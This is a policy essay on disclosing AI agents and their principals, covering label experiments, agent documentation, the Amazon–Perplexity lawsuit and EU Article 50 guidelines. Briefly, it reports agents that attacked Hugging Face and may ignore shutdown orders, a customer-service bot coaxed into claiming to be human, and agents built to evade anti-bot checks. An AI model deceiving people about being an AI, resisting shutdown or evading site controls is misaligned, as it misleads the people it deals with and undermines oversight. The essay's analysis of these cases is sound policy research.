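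Resolving the dispute over uncontrolled agents requires knowing what happens after an operator tries to shut one down. Incident reports should state when the operator gave the shutdown order, whether it reached every copy, and what the agent did next. Descriptions of the harm alone are not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote of OpenAI's "testing", in which models "accessed" Hugging Face, while Hugging Face called the same events an intrusion. Neither term shows whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop.

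## Whether being told changes what people do

Much of the case for AI disclosure assumes that people protect themselves better when they know they are dealing with a machine. Some researchers have tested whether people believed the label, and others whether people trusted the AI less, cooperated with it less or bought less from it. For manipulation, the most important outcome is whether the AI persuades fewer people. Disclosure can change one of these outcomes without changing another, since someone may know that a caller is a machine, dislike it for that reason, and still agree with it.

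### Sales calls and cooperation games

The best-known result comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later, but Article 50(5) of the EU AI Act now rules out delaying it.

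An effect that large would protect many people from a dishonest caller who obeyed the disclosure rule. But customers who turn down a good offer lose out, so sales figures alone can't show whether disclosure left customers better or worse off.

The other early experiment suggests that wariness can leave people worse off. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The researchers told about half the players the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and lied to the rest.

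The bots were slightly better than humans at getting people to cooperate (46% against 41%), but disclosure lowered cooperation with them by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled their advantage. People didn't become more cooperative with a declared bot even after 50 rounds. The researchers also told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so being suspicious of the bots probably didn't increase people's earnings.

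### Trust in the age of ChatGPT

People still trust a counterpart less when they are told it is an AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money, with ChatGPT sometimes deciding on the other player's behalf. The other player was a real person who kept the winnings, but people were still less generous and cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. In one game, 73% trusted a human's decision and 62% trusted ChatGPT's. Across all five games, expected earnings fell by 6%.

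A definite notice changed how players behaved. But when they knew only that their partner might be using ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did with humans, even though they expected other people to delegate to it.

In business, the effect varies a good deal. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a field experiment in which a Chinese freight platform's chatbot dispatcher called 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. A driver looking for a load has more reason to listen than someone getting a sales pitch, so the difference from the sales-call experiment doesn't show that people have since become used to bots. The effect can even be positive. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* found that consumers responded better to advertisements after learning that ChatGPT had helped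 write them.

### Persuasion

Labels have generally done less to stop messages from changing people's opinions. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI wrote every message (GPT-4o, according to a 2025 preprint of the study). The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

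On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. Messages with the AI label raised support by about one point less than those with the human label. That difference could easily be chance, though it was statistically significant among older participants. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than an ordinary one. The researchers also deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views.

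In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Participants' confidence in these beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference to the size of the drop.

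*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a similar design. The 554 participants, from the US and UK, had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Confidence in a conspiracy theory about the pandemic fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 among those who believed the same chatbot was a human. Participants who knew it was an AI also saw it as less neutral.

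Part of the gap may exist because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left unusually trusting people in the group that believed it was. The chatbot also wrote in a human-like style in both groups, which may have seemed odd from a declared AI. Still, this is the best evidence that exposing a bot that poses as a human can weaken its influence, but here the label made false beliefs harder to correct. The Debrief reports a similar problem in another study, in which AI disclosure made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

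The closest test of the EU's rule took place in the week before the rule began to apply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 points with the EU's AI label shown on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

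Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction not to reveal that goal. This cut the shift roughly in half, to 6.3 points. These participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it.

The table shows what people in three of these experiments thought they were dealing with.

| Experiment | What people were told | What they believed |
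|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI wrote the message | 94.6% believed it |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A human expert wrote the message | 89.3% believed it |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Nothing about the author | 39% thought a human wrote it, 31% an AI; the rest were unsure |
| Boissin and colleagues | They were talking to an "expert" | 45% clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI |
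| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Nothing about the chatbot | 98–99% said it was an AI |

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the label could hardly have had an effect, because almost everyone already knew what it disclosed. Prior knowledge doesn't explain the result for the policy messages, where most readers learned something new from the label and it still had no measurable effect.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI label stops people from being defrauded, since researchers can't ethically defraud their participants. The nearest evidence concerns hidden advertising. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after secretly designating a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot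 instructed to promote those books.

A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this to 55.5%. Given the margins of error, the true change could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 12 points. Everyone in the chatbot groups knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment tested disclosure of advertising rather than of AI. The results also suggest that people don't always absorb what they read. After the researchers explained the scheme, the share who wanted to keep their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five points, even in the group that had already seen the warning and labels.

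### Why people can distrust an AI and still agree with it

Someone who cooperates with a partner or buys from a caller relies on the other party's competence or future behaviour, so a person who thinks less of machines has a reason to hold back. An argument is different because people can find a fact convincing whoever presents it. Huang and Wang's analysis of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, supports this. They found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour equally well, though AI had less effect on people's intentions.

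*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people considered an adviser less competent once they learned it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. This is a problem for the argument that disclosure prevents overreliance.

Labels should have more effect when the AI's involvement undermines the evidence. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if the photograph is real. In two experiments on AI-generated images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the images' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. The invented story of the nurse in Fresno is closer to the photograph than to the policy messages, so a label might weaken it more than the persuasion experiments suggest.

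An AI label also leaves out what the AI is trying to do. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings about the AI's motives with 2,144 Americans, who then discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Those who saw this warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests it prompted them to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer notice probably worked in a similar way, although they tested its parts together and can't say which one mattered.

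Persuasion experiments may still understate the effect of an AI label because they keep people in the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat. Outside an experiment, someone who hears that a caller is an AI can hang up before being persuaded. If labels protect people mainly by making them leave, sales calls are better evidence of their effect than these chats, at least while people prefer dealing with a human.

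### When most contacts are AI

An AI notice changes people's beliefs less when they already expect an AI. It raises the chance that a caller is a machine from 10% to 100% if one caller in ten is a machine, but only from 90% to 100% if nine in ten are. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study were close to the second case before they were told anything. In the group without a label, 29.5% even remembered seeing one.

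Whether people will also stop minding is harder to predict. In the sales calls, disclosure did less damage among customers who had experience with AI. But Dvorak and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the losses in their games. Ballot and colleagues suspect that one reason their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' is that people have become warier of chatbots, partly through disappointing experiences with them.

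People may stop avoiding AI even if they still distrust it. A customer who can choose a human loses little by refusing a bot, but if every helpdesk uses bots, refusing one means going without help.

A notice about purpose might hold people's attention longer than "this is an AI", because its content changes from one contact to the next. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people could get used to purpose notices too. Each of these persuasion experiments gave people a single session, so none can show how people would respond after seeing many labels.

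### An AI acting for a named party

No published experiment seems to compare "this is an AI" with "this is an AI acting for" a named company, campaign or person. A few come close:

- Dvorak and colleagues' players knew that ChatGPT was acting for a real person, and trusted it less anyway, but they didn't know who the person was.
- Rauchfleisch and Jungherr described the chatbot's sponsor only as "a campaign promoting this policy".
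- Salvi and colleagues labelled books as sponsored without naming a sponsor.
- DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning showed OpenAI's founder, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, compared with 23% for a milder warning without the picture. But Altman's company made the model and wasn't the client behind the conversation.

An experiment to settle the question would need a medium in which people can't easily recognise an AI, such as telephone calls with a realistic voice. Otherwise, people would again learn nothing new from the label. Volunteers would agree to receive sales calls over several months, and the same agent would call all of them, changing only its opening words.

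| Opening words | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|
| No notice | None |
| "I'm an AI." | Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act |
| "I'm calling for Northfield Insulation." | The US rule on artificial-voice calls |
| "I'm an AI calling for Northfield Insulation." | The European Commission's guidelines on agents |
| "I'm an AI, and my job is to sell you insulation." | None |

The last version is necessary because a company's name often reveals its purpose. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the name or to realising that this was a sales call. The names should include a firm people trust, one they distrust and one they have never heard of. The Supreme Court doubted in *McIntyre* that people learn much from a stranger's name, and the same may be true of an unknown firm's name.

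Half the offers should be fair and half badly overpriced, and the researchers should cancel every sale afterwards. A notice would count as protection only if it increased rejections of the overpriced offers more than rejections of the fair ones. Repeating the calls each month would show whether the effect wore off. A parallel set of campaign calls could measure changes in opinion. Groups of about 500, the size Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, should be enough to detect a five-point difference in opinion, though comparing the firms would take more people.

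If naming the firm had no effect beyond that of saying "I'm an AI", the case for telling people whose agent is calling them would rest on what they can do later, such as complain or sue. If the name helped people reject bad offers even when they already knew the agent's purpose, a rule requiring only AI disclosure would leave out a useful protection. Judging by the results so far, stating the purpose would probably help more than the AI label, and a name would help most when people already had an opinion of the firm.

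## Who discloses, who stays silent, and what silence shows

In the experiments on labels, the researchers made sure people received the notice. Outside those experiments, someone has to choose to give it, and the operators of abusive agents have the least reason to. The value of a disclosure duty therefore depends partly on who complies and on what people can infer about an account with no label.

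### What the makers of agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat assistants that can also take actions, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five are browser agents, which click and type on websites, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. To be included, a product had to handle general tasks with little setup and have either a large audience or a prominent developer.

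Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields per product from documentation, websites, demos and papers, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies responded substantively. They didn't test how the agents behaved. "None found" means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed a feature was absent.

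For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for disclosing to users or third parties that the agent is an AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing by default, but missing documentation doesn't establish that. A company may have its agent introduce itself as an AI in every conversation without publishing a policy on it.

A written instruction to disclose doesn't guarantee disclosure either. The Assembly committee analysis of California's AB 410 describes WIRED's test of a Bland AI customer service bot in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to say that it was an AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human. In a similar role-play, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, OpenAI's voice bot didn't pretend to be human. Such tests are better evidence of compliance than documentation is, but nobody seems to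 have run them across the market.

Part of the gap exists because business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. A platform that doesn't disclose by default may still have customers who label everything. Since August, EU law has put the duty to disclose on whichever company counts as the agent's provider, so some platforms may no longer be able to pass it on.

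The evidence about what agents reveal to websites is firmer. A browser sends each site a short text, the user-agent string, that identifies the program requesting the page. Seven of the 30 products publish a stable string and the internet addresses they use. Anyone can copy the string, so a site needs the addresses to check it. Six products send strings like those of Google's Chrome browser, from home or local addresses, which makes their traffic resemble a person's. This behavior is documented rather than inferred from missing entries. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

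Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a key OpenAI publishes to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature does not identify which user sent it. For the other agents, sites "cannot verify or control agent access", according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

The Index leaves out some of the agents that have caused the most trouble. It covers only ready-made public products, which excludes both the models that OpenAI was testing internally when they attacked Hugging Face and agents put together by hobbyists, such as MJ Rathbun.

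### Amazon and the Comet browser

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed agent involves one of the indexed products, Perplexity's browser Comet, which has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer and of refusing to stop when asked (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

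Amazon knew who the customer was, because the assistant worked inside that person's password-protected account, but it didn't know that software was doing the shopping. By contrast, Tenner's email to Schneier disclosed the AI but not its operator. In the Amazon case, the customer is the operator in the everyday sense, because the customer starts the assistant.

Disclosure laws offered Amazon little help because SB 1001 and Article 50(1) mainly protect people who might mistake a machine for a human, and Comet's assistant was dealing with a shop's website. Amazon relied instead on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered the company to destroy the data it had obtained that way (eWeek's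 *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect.

On 4 August the appeals court threw the injunction out. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out:

1. The customer tells the assistant what to find.
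2. The browser, running on the customer's computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the assistant carries out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. The hacking law punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant, they wrote, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, including its claim that the assistant might not pick the best price. On 10 September, in the latest ruling in the case, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon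 to keep Comet out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The August decision is narrow. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one that contacts a website from its maker's servers. The court didn't rule on contract or tort claims, and it confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now sue the customers themselves. Amazon knows their names and addresses, but few retailers would want to sue their customers over how they shop.

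Amazon has since turned to contract law and its own technical defences. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a pop-up about "an unauthorized AI agent".

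Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon still recognised Muse well enough to block it. A company with Amazon's resources can therefore sometimes detect an undeclared agent, though a small shop may not be able to.

Amazon also told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Amazon may be right that this serves customers badly, but it also has a commercial interest in people seeing those pages. A shopping agent that identified itself would be easier to block, so the makers of a lawful agent can have good reason not to disclose it.

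### Has anyone enforced these rules?

SB 1001 has been in force for more than seven years, and there seems to be no public record of anyone enforcing it. Expectations for enforcement were low from the start. An analysis published by ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, noted that a legislative committee had put the cost of investigating and prosecuting violations in the tens of thousands of dollars, enough, it seemed, for less than one full-time lawyer's work a year. The analysis also found no sign that the legislature had meant to let private individuals sue. According to AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises The Stakes For The Use Of AI Influencers*, many people saw the law as a policy statement before it took effect.

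In July 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained why SB 1001 needed strengthening but mentioned no cases brought under it. Prosecutors may still have used the law in a warning letter or a private settlement. A lack of cases could also mean that most companies complied, though the difficulty of proving intent is a likelier explanation.

People who sue over chatbots have mostly used laws other than disclosure laws. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* counts 30 wiretapping cases over chatbots in 2025, up from 2 in 2021, and calls them the fastest-growing kind of AI litigation against companies that deploy the technology. The newer disclosure laws may produce more cases. California's companion chatbot law lets individuals sue, unlike the state's earlier bot law (National Law Review, *When AI Feels Human*, 2026). *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*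 (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that the state's attorney general also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce recent AI laws.

In the EU, Article 50 has applied for only four months, and the grace period for marking output has just ended. No regulator appears to have announced a fine or published a compliance survey. The companies that signed the code of practice have promised to mark content, but someone would have to test their products to find out whether they do.

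China's labelling rules have been in force for fifteen months. Yu Yonghe's figures show that the major AI services have labelled content on a huge scale, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of unlabelled items. It can't be worked out from the much smaller number of items to which platforms added notices either. Much of what people generate is never posted, so the difference could arise even if every platform complied perfectly.

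A regulator could learn more by testing a random sample of businesses. Its staff could open a chat or call the helpline, check whether a notice appeared, and then ask if they were talking to a human. This would measure compliance among companies that can be contacted this way, but it would miss operators who have something to hide.

### What a missing label shows

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts. AI agents run 3,000 of them, and 60 of those agents are abusive. Honest agents disclose 90% of the time and abusive ones 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and they leave out abuse by humans.

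| | Labelled as AI | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Honest agents | 2,646 | 294 | 2,940 |
| Abusive agents | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| All accounts | 2,649 | 7,351 | 10,000 |
| Share that are abusive agents | 0.11% | 0.78% | 0.60% |

The 7,351 accounts with no label include 57 of the 60 abusive agents, but also every human. An unlabelled account has a 0.78% chance of being an abusive agent, compared with 0.60% for an account picked at random, so treating a missing label as a sign of an abusive agent would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

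Another way to do the calculation is with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often abusive agents lack a label with how often all other accounts do. Abusive agents lack one 95% of the time, and the other accounts lack one 73% of the time (7,294 out of 9,940). The ratio is about 1.3, so a missing label raises the odds of abuse by less than a third.

Better compliance by honest agents would make silence only slightly more informative. If all of them disclosed, the figure for unlabelled accounts would rise only from 0.78% to 0.81%, because the 7,000 humans would still be unlabelled. If only 30% disclosed, it would fall to 0.63%, barely above the figure for all accounts. The 30% case may be closer to current practice, given how few products in the Index have a documented default.

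In this example, the presence of a label is more informative than its absence. A labelled account is about a fifth as likely to be an abusive agent as an account picked at random. But that holds only while abusive operators rarely label their accounts. If people began to trust labelled accounts more, abusive operators could easily add labels.

A missing label is much stronger evidence of abuse when someone can recognise an AI by other means. Excluding the humans leaves 351 unlabelled agents, of which 57 (16%) are abusive, compared with 2% of all agents. A platform that could detect agents reliably would therefore have good reason to investigate the unlabelled ones first. About five in six of them would still be honest, and some would belong to companies with commercial reasons not to disclose, such as the makers of shopping agents.

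The same thing happens gradually as agents replace humans. Suppose agents run 9,000 of the 10,000 accounts and 2% of those agents are abusive, as before. Then 171 of the 2,053 unlabelled accounts (8.3%) are abusive agents, compared with 1.8% of all accounts. In a marketplace that only agents use, a missing label would be a serious warning sign. On social media, few people could tell which situation they were in. The Assembly committee's analysis cites estimates from 2022 that put the share of bots on Twitter between 25% and 68%.

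### Whether operator checks do any better

Voluntary operator identification has the same selection problem, since abusive operators will mostly decline. Suppose the platform in the example invites everyone to attach a verified name. If 40% of the humans and honest agents accept, but only 5% of the abusive agents do, 6,021 accounts remain unverified, and the same 57 abusive agents make up 0.95% of them. A missing name is therefore only slightly stronger evidence of abuse than a missing label.

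The result changes if the platform refuses accounts without a verified operator. The platform then no longer has to infer anything from a missing name. Suppose 95% of the humans and honest agents provide a name, and a quarter of the abusive agents get in with a rented or stolen one.

| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6,650 | 350 |
| Honest agents | 2,793 | 147 |
| Abusive agents | 15 | 45 |

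The share of abusive agents falls from 0.60% to 0.16%. The 15 that remain are also easier to deal with, because the platform can ban the name behind each one and force the operator to find another. But the platform has turned away 497 harmless accounts to exclude 45 abusive ones, about eleven for each. Some of the 350 humans may rely on pseudonyms for safety, as some survivors of domestic violence do, so a platform for political discussion should hesitate far more than a bank to require names.

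The main practical advantage of operator checks over AI disclosure for screening strangers is that a platform can ask everyone for a name without first working out who is a machine. If it instead refused accounts that don't disclose an AI, it would have to exempt humans, who can't truthfully say they are machines, and an abusive agent could then claim to be human.

A platform can spare its human users from checks by checking only agents, but it then needs a way to stop agents from posing as humans. Amazon managed this with Muse, at least at first. A less capable platform might catch only the agents that don't try to hide.

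Refusal also works only on agents that need something from the gatekeeper. An agent that sells goods, for example, needs a marketplace and a way to receive payment. A request for a name would have done little against the agents that attacked Hugging Face with other people's credentials. The 45 abusive agents that the platform refused may move to another that doesn't check.

Gatekeepers can also discourage identification by refusing the agents that comply. If a shop blocks every agent it recognises, an honest operator has the same reason to hide as an abusive one. A website can use ChatGPT Agent's signature to admit the agent with some confidence, but also to block it with a single rule. If most sites block it, other developers will have little reason to add signatures to their own agents.

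## How the two duties come to be treated as one

A shop can tell from the signature on a ChatGPT Agent request that the request came from OpenAI's software, but not which customer sent the agent. If the shop then logs the request as "verified: OpenAI", a manager could easily conclude that the shop knows who sent the agent.

The two duties are easily mistaken for one because a trustworthy label needs somebody to vouch for it. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, proposed marking agents' web requests, perhaps with a line as simple as "AI_generated: True". Anyone could forge such a line, and an attacker might mark a real person's messages as AI-generated to undermine trust in them. Chan therefore wanted providers to sign their marks so that outsiders could check who made them and whether anyone had altered them. A recipient who wanted to know only whether an AI was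 involved would then also learn which company supplied it, much as China's metadata names the service that generated a file.

### Words with two meanings

The usual vocabulary covers both duties, so people can agree on a phrase while wanting different things.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What it means there | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Identify itself" | Walsh's red flag law | Say that it is a machine | Say whose machine it is |
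| "Artificial identity" | California's SB 1001 | The fact that a bot is artificial | The false name a bot uses |
| "Transparency" | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Telling people that AI is involved | Being open about who is responsible |
| "Traceability" | Srinivasan's proposal on liability | Following harm back to a responsible party | Following a file back to the software that made it |

Even a single document can state the duty to disclose AI clearly in one place and ambiguously in another. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a summary of the EU's draft guidelines, says that an AI system dealing with people "must identify itself as AI". Its practical advice further down is to make sure that the AI "identifies itself directly at the point of interaction". A product manager who read only the advice might reasonably add the company's name without disclosing that the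 system is an AI.

Some proposals join the duties because it is convenient to add a new requirement to an existing law. Chan and colleagues suggested that agent identifiers could form part of existing duties to inform humans that they are dealing with an AI. This makes some sense, since an identifier that shows which agent is calling also shows that the caller is an agent. But those duties exist for the person in the conversation, who can do little with an identifier, while identifiers mainly help platforms and investigators. Lawmakers who had agreed only to a notice could end up with an identification scheme without having debated who may look up the identifiers.

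### Paragraph 31 of the EU guidelines

The most important example is in the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 50(1) requires only an AI notice, but paragraph 31 of the guidelines also requires agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission justifies this as transparency about who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does, which is a good reason to identify principals.

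The requirement was added late. In the draft it published on 8 May for four weeks of comment, the European Commission (2026) asked only that agents disclose that they are AI.

| | May draft | Final text, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those designed to interact with people | Those capable of interacting with people |
| What an agent discloses | That it is an AI | That it is an AI, and whom it acts for |
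| If the provider can't predict whom the agent will meet | The agent discloses itself wherever it is likely to meet a person | Much the same, but the provider must build this into the agent's architecture |
| Digital wallets | In a footnote | In a footnote |
| A private person's deepfake of a mayor, shared to criticise local policy | Needs a label | Apparently needs no label from that person |

The last row makes the change in the second row look odd. Between May and July, the Commission relaxed the rules for private people who post deepfakes, but it decided that an agent should name the person it acts for, with no stated exception for private people.

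The draft already touched on identification in its footnote on wallets. There, the Commission suggests that credentials held in the EU's digital identity wallets could verify an agent's "identity, attributes, and authorisations". The footnote belongs to a passage about ways for agents to disclose their "AI identity" (paragraph 36 in the final text), so the Commission isn't telling providers to use wallets to name principals. But because an authorisation has to come from someone, a credential that proves what an agent is allowed to do will often reveal whom it acts for, even if the recipient only wanted to know whether it was an AI.

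It isn't clear who wanted the addition. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), from an association of small software developers, asked that disclosure duties apply to agents only when they deal with a human, not when they call other software. It did not ask for agents to name their principals. DIHK's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly*, from the German chambers of commerce, already opposed extending the duties to other actors without a binding legal basis, and EuroCommerce (2026), which represents European retailers, warned that the draft risked going beyond the Act's scope.

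### What lawyers made of it

Law firms noticed the new duty but mostly presented it to clients as settled. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists it among the additions since May. DLA Piper calls the treatment of agents "noteworthy", and William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* describes the Commission's reading of Article 50(1) as "decisively agentic". Both firms and Paul, Weiss state that agents "must" disclose whom they act for.

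Reed Smith comes closer to questioning the duty. It observes that the extent of these expectations isn't obvious from Article 50 itself, and that much of the detail appears only in the guidelines. But its main concern is that repeated disclosures will annoy customers.

According to Stephenson Harwood's summary, an agent must restate whom it is acting for at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. This goes further than the Commission's paragraph 31, which requires agents only to disclose "themselves" at those steps, and only to the people instructing them, who presumably know whose agents they are.

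Civil-liberties groups couldn't object to the new duty during the consultation, because the draft didn't contain it. In *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines*, Lemke and Böswald, researchers at the think tank interface, welcomed the AI notice as a necessary but not sufficient condition for trust. EFF's arguments about anonymous speakers would apply much more strongly to paragraph 31 than to a notice that reads only "AI".

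### Can guidance create the duty?

The guidelines are not binding, and the fines are for breaking the Act. If a regulator fined a provider because its agent said "I'm an AI" but didn't say who it was acting for, the provider could reply that the agent had given the only notice Article 50(1) mentions.

Other parts of the guidelines would help the provider. Paragraph 35, which sets out the substance of the notice, mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the counterpart. The Commission also accepts that consumer law may require other disclosures unrelated to whether an AI is involved, which suggests that it distinguishes the two kinds of information.

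A duty to identify the principal probably wouldn't survive a challenge if it rested on Article 50(1) alone. The regulator's best argument would rely on the purpose of the transparency duties, which the Commission says is to reduce impersonation, manipulation and fraud. An agent that discloses it is an AI but hides its principal can still do all three. A court might use that purpose to interpret an unclear phrase, but no phrase in Article 50(1) seems unclear enough to mean "and on whose behalf".

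It may still have a good deal of practical effect. In a Conventus Law analysis of the May draft, Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird wrote that the disclaimer about binding force "carries limited weight", because authorities will probably follow the guidelines closely and expect companies to justify any departure. Belitz also noted that the AI Act never uses the word "agent". The Commission considered adding rules on agents through the recent amending law, but decided against it and then covered them in guidance. The point is stronger now, because the draft Belitz analyzed required only AI disclosure.

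Some authorities seem to attach little importance to the addition. The European Commission's own question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes the duty as telling people that they are interacting with AI and doesn't mention principals. Neither does AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, in which the Slovenian regulator explains the final guidelines and confirms that they cover agents. Short summaries leave things out, so these omissions are only weak evidence of how regulators will act.

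The question matters less for many commercial agents because the EU's Consumer Rights Directive already requires a trader who phones a consumer to sell something to say at the start who is calling and on whose behalf. The agent selling roof insulation to a pensioner therefore has to name the firm regardless of paragraph 31. The addition matters most where no such law applies, which includes much of what private people do.

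### What a private person's agent would have to say

Suppose Marta Nowak uses a company's AI agent to email ten landlords about renting a flat. Her use is personal, so she has no duties as a deployer, but the company still has duties as the agent's provider. If the Commission is right, the company has to design the agent to write something like "I'm an AI acting for Marta Nowak".

Paragraph 31 doesn't specify whether that means her full name or whether "for a private tenant" would be enough. The Commission's concern with accountability suggests the full name. But the same guidelines tell providers not to process information about who created AI-generated content when they mark it under Article 50(2). It would be odd if a provider had to keep Marta's name out of the marking in a picture but put it at the top of her emails.

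If Marta wrote the emails herself, she could leave out her surname until a landlord replied, perhaps because she worried that some would reject a foreign one. Someone using an agent to approach a journalist about their employer has an even stronger reason to wait. Paragraph 31, read literally, would deny both of them a choice they'd have if they wrote without AI. "For a private individual" is probably the better reading here, at least until there is a contract to sign.

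The provider also cannot tell whether the name is true. It can add a field for the principal's name and tell the agent to include it, but a fraudster can enter any name. Checking each name against a digital wallet would make lying harder, but people would then need official credentials to enquire about a flat.

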